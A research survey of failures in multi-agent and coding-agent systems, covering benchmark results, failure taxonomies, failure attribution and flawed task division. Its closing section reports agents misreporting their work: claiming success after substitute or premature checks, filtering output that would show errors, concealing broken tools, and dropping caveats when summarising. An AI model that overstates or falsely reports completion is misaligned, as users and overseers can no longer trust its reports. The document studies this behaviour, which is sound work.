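Coding benchmarks allow a similar comparison if the share of tests passed is used to measure success on the parts. This measure is rough, because one fault can cause hundreds of tests to fail and some faults cause no failures. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave agents a working program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild it from scratch. Hidden tests compared the rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's, using a median of 770 tests per program across 200 programs. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs.

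A program that passes 95% of 770 tests still fails 38 of them. The paper warns that even one failure can come from a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of a program works.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a list of subtasks. Each of its 112 tasks is a network of interdependent development units, each with its own tests. The benchmark has more than 5,300 units, or about 47 per task.

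Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding agents on samples from both benchmarks, and also on RepoZero, which asks agents to rebuild code in another programming language, and NL2Repo, which asks them to build a repository from a written specification. The figures below are for each agent working alone, though the study also covers runs with sub-agents. The first number in each pair is the average share of tests passed, and the second is the share of tasks fully solved.

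| Benchmark | Tasks sampled | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Kimi Code (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero | 150 | 71.2% / 40.0% | 64.9% / 42.7% | 66.7% / 37.3% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 86.2% / 34.6% | 88.4% / 57.7% | 87.9% / 57.7% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 52.1% / 21.4% | 45.8% / 7.1% | 62.5% / 25.0% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 53.5% / 0% | 1.8% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |

On NL2Repo, Codex and Claude Code were about two percentage points apart on tests, but Codex finished nine of 26 repositories and Claude Code finished 15, a gap of 23 points. On ProgramBench, Codex passed more than half the tests but finished no programs. The other two agents scored very low there, probably more because their runs were short than because of how parts combine. Their runs averaged about 40 minutes, while the original evaluation allowed six hours.

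Failures cluster in LoopsBench as they do in the logistics tasks. Tasks have about 47 units each and about half the tests pass, so if failures were independent, almost no task would be completed. Yet Codex fully solved six of the 28. It passed an average of only about 39% of the tests on the other 22, so its overall score of 52.1% doesn't describe either group.

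## Which failures do studies of multi-agent systems record?

Researchers study the failures of multi-agent systems by reading traces, the step-by-step records of runs, and labelling what went wrong. Three such studies together cover thousands of runs, but none has a category for completion failures. They count behaviours that can lead to one, such as skipping a check or overwriting a file, and their percentages are easy to misread.

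### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems working on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of expected failures, noted what they saw, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

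Three annotators tested the resulting definitions by labelling 15 traces in batches of five, settling disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77 on the same scale. It found 77% of the labels they had given, and 83% of its own labels matched theirs. The model's kappa of 0.77 is a better guide to the reliability of the dataset than the annotators' 0.88, because only the model labelled 1,432 of the traces.

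| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
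| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
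| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |

Cemri and colleagues call these figures prevalence, but they appear to be shares of all failure labels, since they sum to 100%. The paper's own counts show that they cannot be shares of runs. In 400 of the 1,642 traces, all from runs with open-weight models, step repetition occurs 327 times, at most once per trace. Those 327 traces alone are 20% of the total, more than the 15.7% in the table. The difference matters a great deal for verification, because in those 400 runs, no or incomplete verification accounts for 10% of the labels but occurs in 47% of the runs.

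The verification category, at 23.5% of labels, is the closest to the failure studied here. One of its modes, premature termination, means stopping before the objectives are met, and the other two mean that a check was missing, partial or wrong. Several modes elsewhere in the table can also leave the goal unmet when every subtask is finished. An agent that disobeys the task specification may deliver a complete result that breaks one of the user's requirements. An agent that withholds information can make another agent's correct work useless. In one trace, an agent managing a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. By contrast, repeating steps and not recognising when to stop, which together make up 28% of labels, mostly describe runs that go on too long.

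MAST has no separate mode for a false completion report or for subtasks that together do not achieve the goal. An annotator would probably label a false completion report as incorrect verification or as a mismatch between reasoning and action, depending on what the agent had written beforehand.

A run can also receive a failure label and still succeed, as when a reviewer checks carelessly but the work is correct. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and of MetaGPT, another simulated software company. They found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. The percentages fit a sample of only 10 successes and 20 failures, so the difference between them means little.

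The systems studied are now old. Most runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or other models from 2024 and early 2025, in frameworks where agents with fixed roles take turns talking. The framework's design affected failures, as did the model. When both used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification, perhaps because ChatDev has dedicated testing and review phases.

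### Failures among parallel coding agents

Li and colleagues studied much newer systems in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each attempted 354 coding tasks twice, once alone and once with the option of creating workers, which produced 1,062 runs with workers available. In those runs, the orchestrator decided during the run whether to create any workers and what to give them.

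Two annotators independently read each of these runs alongside the same agent's solo run on the same task and the test results of both. They labelled coordination failures, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.77. They found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns in 650 runs and gave the other 412 runs no label.

| Category | Share of instances | Largest pattern | Other patterns that can leave a goal unmet |
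|---|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration | 28.5% | Too many workers for the time available, 19.2% | Work that no agent owns, 2.0% |
| Execution governance | 29.0% | Workers stopped early, 15.9% | Failed work that nobody takes over, 5.2%; a verifier's result that never returns, 2.1% |
| Global context management | 9.3% | Retries that start from nothing, 3.1% | Incomplete briefs, 2.9%; unverified global completion, 2.2% |
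| Shared state and merge | 33.2% | An agent overwriting the deliverable, 14.9% | Agents changing the same file, 5.2% |

The pattern nearest to a completion failure is unverified global completion, in which the orchestrator declares the whole task finished without fully checking the combined result. It occurred 18 times, so it affected at most 1.7% of the runs. Concurrent writes, in which agents change the same or related files without coordinating, were more common, with 213 instances. They make up 26.5% of all instances and 62.9% of the instances in Codex.

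As with MAST, some runs labelled with failures still succeeded. In one, a worker replaced files that the orchestrator had already written and built. The orchestrator noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the program passed its test. About a third of the instances are what Li and colleagues call performance failures, in which the agents waste time or effort without breaking any coordination requirement. This taxonomy also has no separate pattern for a worker's false report.

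### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 23.5% for verification in MAST and the 2.2% for unverified completion in the newer study measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a tenfold improvement. The newer study, by Li and colleagues, spreads problems with checking over several patterns. Adding missing verifier results and merges made after verification brings its total to 5.2%. The total rises fourfold, to 21.1%, if early stopping of workers counts as premature termination, which MAST's definition seems to allow.

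The studies also differ in scope. MAST covers faults anywhere in a run, including an agent misreading its instructions or repeating itself. The parallel study covers only coordination between an orchestrator and its workers, so an ordinary coding mistake by one worker gets no label, however much damage it does. Both sets of percentages are shares of labels, so the figure for one kind of failure depends on how often the others occur. If the coding agents had never overwritten each other's files, unverified completion would have risen to 3.0% of the instances without happening any more often.

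The tasks largely determine which other failures are common. Agents that take turns in a conversation rarely make conflicting edits to a file, and MAST has no failure mode for it. Li and colleagues mostly set large building tasks with a time limit, such as 40 minutes to recreate a command-line tool. Creating too many workers is a serious mistake under those conditions, because the deadline stops any that haven't finished. Newer models may well repeat themselves less and check their work more, but the comparison can't establish this because the framework, tasks and labels also changed.

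The labels also differ in how closely they describe the cause of a failure. If an orchestrator assigns nobody to write a component and then delivers the program without it, "no implementation owner" describes the original fault, while "incomplete verification" describes the missed chance to catch it. MAST's modes are mostly observed behaviours, and Cemri and colleagues point out that similar-looking behaviours can have different causes. Missing information, for example, may have been withheld, ignored or lost from an agent's context. Li and colleagues get somewhat closer to the cause by comparing each run with a solo run. But agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence that coordination caused the difference in results.

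Neither percentage is the rate of completion failure. Measuring that rate would require counting the runs in which the system told the user the job was done and checking how many met the goal.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified failures in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The goal isn't divided into subtasks, but the moment when the group treats the question as settled is comparable to the moment when every subtask is finished.

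The taxonomy comes from 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models. Each debate ran for more than one round, and the subjects included medicine, finance, ethics and coding. Language models did most of the labelling. On a sample of 200 debates that people also labelled, the automatic labels for the six broad categories had an accuracy of 0.91. A debate can carry several labels. Failures to recover from an error appear in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures in reaching consensus in 83.4%.

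The first figure partly reflects how the sample was chosen, because a group that ends on a wrong answer has by definition not corrected it. A comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more useful, and 91.2% of these also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agreeing too early occurred in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. Holding on to a wrong framing of the question occurred in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, since the model that built the taxonomy had the information that the debates had failed. However, a general tendency to find fault with failed debates should also have raised their rate of reasoning errors, which was the same as in the successful debates.

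A minority of agents began with the right answer and failed to persuade the group in 13.5% of debates, and such a minority succeeded in 5.8%. Adding agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and teams of seven failed about as often as teams of three. Letting the agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. This fits Heng's proof that messages alone cannot supply a fact no agent has observed. Pitre and colleagues warn that their corpus leaves out software development and other work in which agents interact through files. Most of the failures in the parallel study arose in such work.

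### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

These taxonomies sort failures by kind. To repair a system, a developer also wants to know which agent caused a failure and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The standard test is Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), a set of expert-labeled failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

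Current models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on transcripts from Who&When. On short transcripts, averaging nine steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 66.7% of the time and the right step 50.8% of the time. On long ones, averaging 29 steps, it scored 82.1% and 35.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step slightly more often than Opus 5 on short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on long ones. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, in which case each lead is a single transcript.

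Zheng and colleagues argue that models can locate more failures than they identify when asked. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. The classifiers found the right step in 37% to 48% of short transcripts, while the same models, when asked directly, found it in at most 24%. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, so they may have learned where in a transcript the experts tend to place the blame.

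Missing evidence explains part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failed runs and includes the agents' inputs and configurations. Adding this information raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for identifying the right agent and from 17% to 30% for identifying the right step. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only to 33%. These methods were given the correct answer to the task, which a developer often lacks. Without it, the versions that worked from full traces alone found the right step 26% of the time.

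Better records do not determine what counts as the cause when every step was locally right. Suppose the room payment for the business trip had gone through, bringing the three bookings to $3,100, with each within its $1,200 limit. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. Here, that would be the orchestrator's briefs, whose limits allowed too much spending. *DCFA* (2026) uses the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which would also be the briefs.

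*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from a different test, which is whether correcting one step and letting the rest of the run unfold makes the failure disappear. Correcting the briefs would remove the failure, and so would making any one of the three bookings $100 cheaper, even though no worker broke its instructions. The paper accepts that several steps in one run may pass this test.

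Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier mistake, they place the failure where that agent missed it. An orchestrator responsible for adding up the prices would then be at fault for its last step, when it told the user the trip was ready. The same overspend can therefore be traced to the beginning, middle or end of the run, depending on the rule. Each answer suggests a workable repair, whether lower limits, a shared record of spending or a final check of the total.

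Some researchers no longer assume that each failure has a single cause. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents in one run, each with its own faulty steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure. Its criteria include signs such as unhandled error messages and identical searches repeated without result, neither of which would appear in a run where three bookings succeeded but the goal was not met.

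Human experts also disagree. Three experts hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely on the step, at 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, but a rule required them to choose just one.

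According to In and colleagues, the low scores on earlier benchmarks reflect this forced choice more than any weakness in the models. They had each model analyse each run three times and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models clearly find many of the steps that people find suspicious. But the experts disagreed among themselves, so matching their ranking is limited evidence about causes, and the study did not test whether correcting the top-ranked step would have made the run succeed.

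Mistakes in dividing the goal into subtasks are probably among the hardest to locate. In runs of Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, Chen and colleagues found the step where the mistake occurred in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first. Late failures tend to leave visible traces, such as conflicting evidence or a command that does not run. A bad division of the work can go unnoticed for many steps because the agents that follow it do what they were told.

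## What is lost when a goal is divided and handed out?

An orchestrator can lose part of the goal before any worker starts. It may create no subtask for something the user asked for, leave a requirement out of a brief, or give two workers parts that must connect without specifying how they connect. In their 1,062 runs of coding agents, Li and colleagues found 16 cases of work assigned to no one, 23 of incomplete briefs and 5 of missing interfaces. These make up only 5.5% of the coordination failures they labelled, but such mistakes are harder to spot than two agents overwriting the same file.

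### Work that no subtask covers

The worst case came from Kimi Code, which had to rebuild a Python package called verifiers. It created five workers and assigned them the parsers and scoring rubrics, the utilities and scripts, the documentation, the example environments, and a mock client for testing. It did not assign anyone the core environment module, on which much of the rest depended, so the package would have been incomplete even if all five workers had done their jobs perfectly. The rebuilt package passed none of the official tests.

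Kimi Code divided the work on another package, justext, more successfully. Eight workers handled the surrounding files and checks while the orchestrator wrote the core text-extraction algorithm. Both this attempt and Kimi Code's solo attempt passed every test, but the divided one took about 8 minutes instead of 12.

One of the workers on verifiers did report that the missing environment classes made end-to-end testing impossible. It could notice the omission because its work depended on them. Such a warning is less likely when the subtasks are independent. The flight and hotel workers in the business trip, for instance, would have had no reason to ask about a forgotten meeting room.

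### Requirements missing from the brief, and false ones added

The user's specification for the icecream package required a particular import command to also make the package's metadata available. Kimi Code gave the packaging job to a worker without telling it to update the list that controls this, and the worker returned the file unchanged. Li and colleagues found no sign in the run that any agent had dealt with the requirement, but the finished package still passed all the official tests. A missing instruction can therefore be harmless, or go unnoticed because the tests don't cover it.

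Orchestrators also add assumptions to briefs. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up facts such as when several books were published. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator without web access had to give each question to a worker that could search. When asked about the book *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator assumed it was a film and told its worker to find the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The worker could have followed this brief exactly and still given the user the wrong answer.

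The errors depended on what the orchestrator already knew. For facts older than the models' training data, the single agent and the orchestrator with workers both averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%. When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, it scored 64%. Dividing the questions lowered average accuracy only when the orchestrator was not likely to recognise the book or product, and then by about 10 points. Bad briefs explain only some of this drop, since Stojanovska and colleagues also found orchestrators that rejected correct answers and workers that did not mention failed searches.

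### Interfaces that nobody defined

On python-fsutil, a file-handling package, Kimi Code gave the implementation and the tests to different workers without fully describing the functions they shared. One worker wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while the worker writing the tests expected text such as "755". Either format would have worked if both workers had used it. The first combined test run produced nine failures, and the orchestrator had to reconcile the two versions.

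*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured this problem on 51 tasks that each required writing a Python class, a unit of code whose functions work on the same stored data. Two agents each wrote half of the functions, and a program pasted the halves together. Neither agent saw the code that set up the stored data. Chacón Sartori told one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, two incompatible ways of storing the data. For comparison, a single agent that saw the set-up code wrote the whole class.

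| What the specification contained | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

More detail greatly helped the two agents, but it helped the single agent about as much, so the gap between them stayed near 30 points. In another experiment, which varied who could see the set-up code, Chacón Sartori attributed 16 points of the gap to splitting the work and 11 to the hidden information. The opposing preferences were artificial and probably made the clash more common than in practice. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, is also from 2025. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of interface detail, which the case studies cannot do.

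### How much of the specification reaches the worker

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) is a benchmark in which information has to pass between agents. It has 851 task templates, including 650 bug reports from open-source projects and 161 tasks written for the benchmark. Some critical requirements of these 161 tasks appear only in the full specification. The operating system enforces the limits of each team's three roles by running each agent in a container that holds only the files it may use.

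| Role | Can read the full specification | Can change files and run commands | Can approve the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Executor | No | Yes | No |
| Verifier | Yes | No | Yes |

The Executor starts with a short summary of the task and depends on the Planner's messages for the rest. The Verifier can read the Executor's files and test logs but cannot run tests. When the team has finished, a deterministic script checks the work and gives it a partial score between 0 and 1. A task passes only if every check succeeds.

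Kim and colleagues measured what got through by searching 792 runs for the critical terms in the specifications of 15 tasks. On average, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the terms, while the Executor's commands and file edits, together with the results it got back, contained 24%. The Executor's work contained an average of 21% of the terms the Planner had sent, with a median of 13%.

Kim and colleagues call this measure a lower bound on how much of the Planner's information reached the Executor, because an agent can meet a requirement without writing the term for it. An agent told to make a search "case-insensitive", for example, may just convert all the text to lower case. The Executor therefore did not necessarily ignore three-quarters of the requirements. The Planner itself omits about a fifth of the terms, but most of the measured drop comes after the message arrives, so a more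 complete brief would fix only part of it.

One missing sentence can decide a task. In a project that mixed three programming languages, the build failed because each language's tools expected a different arrangement of files, and only the specification stated which arrangement was correct. An agent without the specification picked the wrong one and scored 0.10. The full team scored 1.00 after the Planner passed the instruction on. (A single agent with the specification scored 0.45, having spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build.)

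Such cases are not typical. In a test of 155 tasks, all with Gemini 3 Flash, adding the Planner to a team of Executor and Verifier raised the average score by 2.4 points out of 100, with the gain concentrated in hard tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested whether passing on requirements explains when a team beats a single agent. If it does, the team's advantage should be largest where an agent without the specification falls furthest behind one that has it. They found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.45. But a higher single-agent score widens the gap between those two agents and shrinks the team's advantage, which produces some negative correlation by itself, so the result is weak evidence against the explanation.

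Human teams working under the same restrictions had similar trouble. In 14 of 32 survey responses, they named information missing between roles as a main cause of difficulty. Only time pressure was named more often, in 17 responses.

### Tasks that are easy to divide

Some systems rarely fail because of how they divide the goal. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) trained one agent to set subgoals and another to carry them out in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Bad subgoals explained 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the other failures came from errors in carrying out the subgoals.

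ALFWorld tasks are easier to divide than the coding projects. There are only six broad types, and the planning agent had learned from examples of correct subgoals. To put a credit card on a shelf, it first told the other agent to find the card, "likely on drawer, but maybe elsewhere", and then to move it to the shelf. Completing both steps plainly achieves the goal. Only one agent acts at a time, so the agents don't have to agree on an interface. The planning agent also set each new subgoal after seeing the result of the last, whereas Kimi Code assigned all five parts of verifiers without that feedback.

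The percentages are also low because the other agent failed often. The models were small and completed only about half to two-thirds of the ALFWorld tasks. If they had been better at opening drawers and picking up objects, the same six planning mistakes would have made up a larger share of the failures.

Models can split simpler problems into subtasks almost perfectly. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every step of the correct three-step breakdown for arithmetic problems that combine two smaller calculations. The problems were easy enough that it also solved all of them without breaking them down.

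Delegation can also cover parts of a goal that a single agent would neglect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared six models on reviews of large sets of files, once with worker agents forbidden and once with them required. Requiring workers raised the share of files the agents opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. In this task, every file has a reviewer as long as the orchestrator assigns the whole list, and reviewers seldom need to know what the others have decided.

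### What an orchestrator can do before work starts

The most direct safeguard against missing owners is a table that lists every requirement in the request and assigns it to somebody. For the business trip, part of it might look like this:

| Requirement | Owner | Information the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of $3,000 or less | Orchestrator | All three prices |
| Hotel desk open on arrival | Hotel worker | Landing time, from the flight worker |
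| Reserved meeting room | Room worker | Meeting date and a share of the budget |

An empty cell in the second column would have exposed the mistake with verifiers, and the third column shows what each brief must contain. The table is an informal version of the completeness test from requirements engineering, and it can include only requirements that somebody has thought of. The evidence for such tables also comes more from examples like these than from measured improvements.

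Developers can tell the orchestrator what a brief must include. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, require each brief to give the reason for the subtask, the background, the constraints and scope, the expected deliverables, and the criteria for accepting them. Such instructions would have helped the worker on icecream only if they had led the orchestrator to include the import requirement in the brief.

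Sending workers the original request along with the brief removes that dependence on the orchestrator's memory. A worker that had also seen the user's question about books could have noticed that its brief described a film. Stojanovska and colleagues saw limited gains from other instructions, which told workers to report failed searches and forbade agents to repeat a query in different words. Neither instruction addresses false details in a brief.

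Having the full specification does not always improve an agent's work, however. Kim and colleagues ran 13 models as single agents on 90 tasks, with and without the full specification. Six models passed more tasks with it, six passed fewer, and one passed the same number. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 32 with it and 30 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7 with it and 25 without, a drop so large that some other difference between the two set-ups probably also contributed.

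For interfaces, the orchestrator can settle the shared decisions first and give them to every worker who needs them. Kimi Code did this when rebuilding seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. It wrote the common file reader and the program that dispatches commands, then gave 20 workers their own files and the shared interface. The division was sound, but the run reached its time limit before most of the workers had finished, and the rebuilt tool passed only 92 of 440 tests.

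In Chacón Sartori's experiments, two agents given full descriptions and examples passed more than twice as many tests as two given only function names, which supports writing the interface down. He also gave a third agent the two incompatible halves and the full specification. Its merged code passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as a single agent's code. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves did not improve the result. But an agent with the full specification can rewrite the class instead of merging the halves, so the recovery may be due more to one agent doing the whole job than to a good merge.

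Written agreements can also fail. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of pairs of coding agents, describes agents that applied an agreed interface in different ways and others that kept following an old version after the interface had changed.

The orchestrator can avoid some of these agreements by dividing later work only after earlier results return. It could book the flight first and then give the hotel worker the actual landing time, though the hotel worker would have to wait. Park and Kwon's system sets one subgoal at a time, and it scored 60.7% on a set of simulated science tasks, compared with 56.0% for a version that chose actions without subgoals. Because that version had no subgoals at all, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from setting them one at a time. Waiting also helps only if the orchestrator acts on the results. With verifiers, a worker's report had already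 pointed to the missing module, but the package still failed every test.

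## Why do workers report unfinished work as finished?

A worker can report unfinished work as finished even when its brief is complete. In most cases that researchers have traced in detail, the worker had done real work but claimed more than that work established, often after a check that seemed to confirm the claim. A plausible broader explanation is that training rewards agents for claiming success, but this is largely untested.

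### What agents get wrong about their own work

The most detailed evidence comes from real sessions with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 sessions for problems that developers had objected to. They found 16,118, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these misreports and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. They compared each claim with the session's records, set aside 56 claims they couldn't settle from the records, and classified the other 339, placing a few in more than one class.

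| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In the largest group of overstatements, 110 claims, the agent said it had covered everything when a required part was missing or a problem remained. In another 71, it promised behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one.

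The 69.3% is a share of only those claims that users challenged and agents admitted were wrong. It may well exaggerate how common overstated success is among false claims, because users who try a broken feature will complain, but few users check an agent's count of files. To estimate how often reports contain errors, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that described work, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This figure includes errors of every kind, so the share of reports that wrongly announced finished work could be much lower.

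### Checking a substitute for the requirement

In one case Yang and colleagues describe, a user wanted an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the project's main repository, and the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried another branch name in the main repository, then found the mistake, pushed to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

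The tests and the successful push were real, but neither showed that the changes had reached the pull request. In another case, an agent tried to fix a plugin that hung on startup, then tested it with a stand-in for the program it connects to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung again the next time the user tried it.

Sometimes the agent hasn't run the relevant code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares their final reports with records of what they did. In the tasks that required building a new agent, the records contradicted six reports. In four of these, the agent claimed that code worked or had been verified, although it had never run the final version.

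These records show that agents claim success based on a substitute check or no check at all, but not why an agent chose the substitute. The full test may have been slow or unavailable, or the agent may not have noticed that the substitute differed from it.

### Checking too early

A check can also test the right thing at the wrong time. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in running business applications. In a separate stress test based on one of the tasks, an outside process that the agent couldn't reach restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent also had to state whether it had resolved the fault.

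In 17 runs of the original task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time. In 17 runs of the modified task, it reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. Each of the 11 false reports followed a test write to the database that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues therefore describe these as overconfident reports after a passing check, not claims made after the agent had seen the fault persist. They present the test as evidence that their grading rejects false reports. It is weak evidence of how often agents make such reports, because it used one agent configuration on one artificial task.

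In the main benchmark's 3,000 runs, agents often stopped too soon even without such a trap. In 756 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent declared the repair complete while the service was still outside its normal limits. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. At most 15 of those 549 declarations were correct, because only 15 of the 595 partial repairs passed.

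Waiting longer would have helped in only some of these cases. Fu and colleagues examined 340 runs in which the agent made every change in the reference repair and broke no safety rule, but the service still failed. In some, the agent stopped while a queue was draining or a restart was under way. More often, the fault had left damage that still needed clearing, such as duplicate records. Agents that kept working also risked breaking a good repair. Runs with no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for runs with further changes. A worker needs to watch the service under normal traffic for a while and leave a working repair alone.

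### Failures that produce no error

The agent that added code to create missing database tables received no error when that code discarded every command. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in a search tool that returned too few results. The agent raised the default limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. The edit had succeeded, and nothing in the program would have triggered a warning.

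An agent can also miss an error by filtering out the output that would show it. One agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find one.

These cases show that silent failures can lead to false reports, but making errors visible may not prevent them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites experiments in which Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools or left out files they needed. Agents concealed the obstacle and reported success.

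### Caveats that disappear from the summary

A doubt can disappear when one agent summarises another's work. In one case, an audio player made no sound, and the agent assigned to assess the problem suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing in the session had isolated it as the cause. The false statement here was an explanation, not a claim of completion, but "might be fixed" could become "fixed" in the same way.

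Some indirect evidence suggests that delegation makes this more common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, file reviews were more complete when models had to delegate to workers. But when reviews were still incomplete, the Claude models' final reports were misleading more often than when the models worked alone. The GPT models' reports were misleading in nearly all incomplete reviews, with or without workers. The increase for the Claude models could be because workers' caveats were lost, or because the remaining gaps were smaller and harder for an orchestrator to notice. The experiment did not trace what each worker had disclosed.

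### Does training reward claims of success?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever a grader scores highly. If the grader reads a confident report without checking the work, a false claim of completion can earn the same reward as a true one, and admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and reports of completion over accurate self-reporting, but they did not test this.

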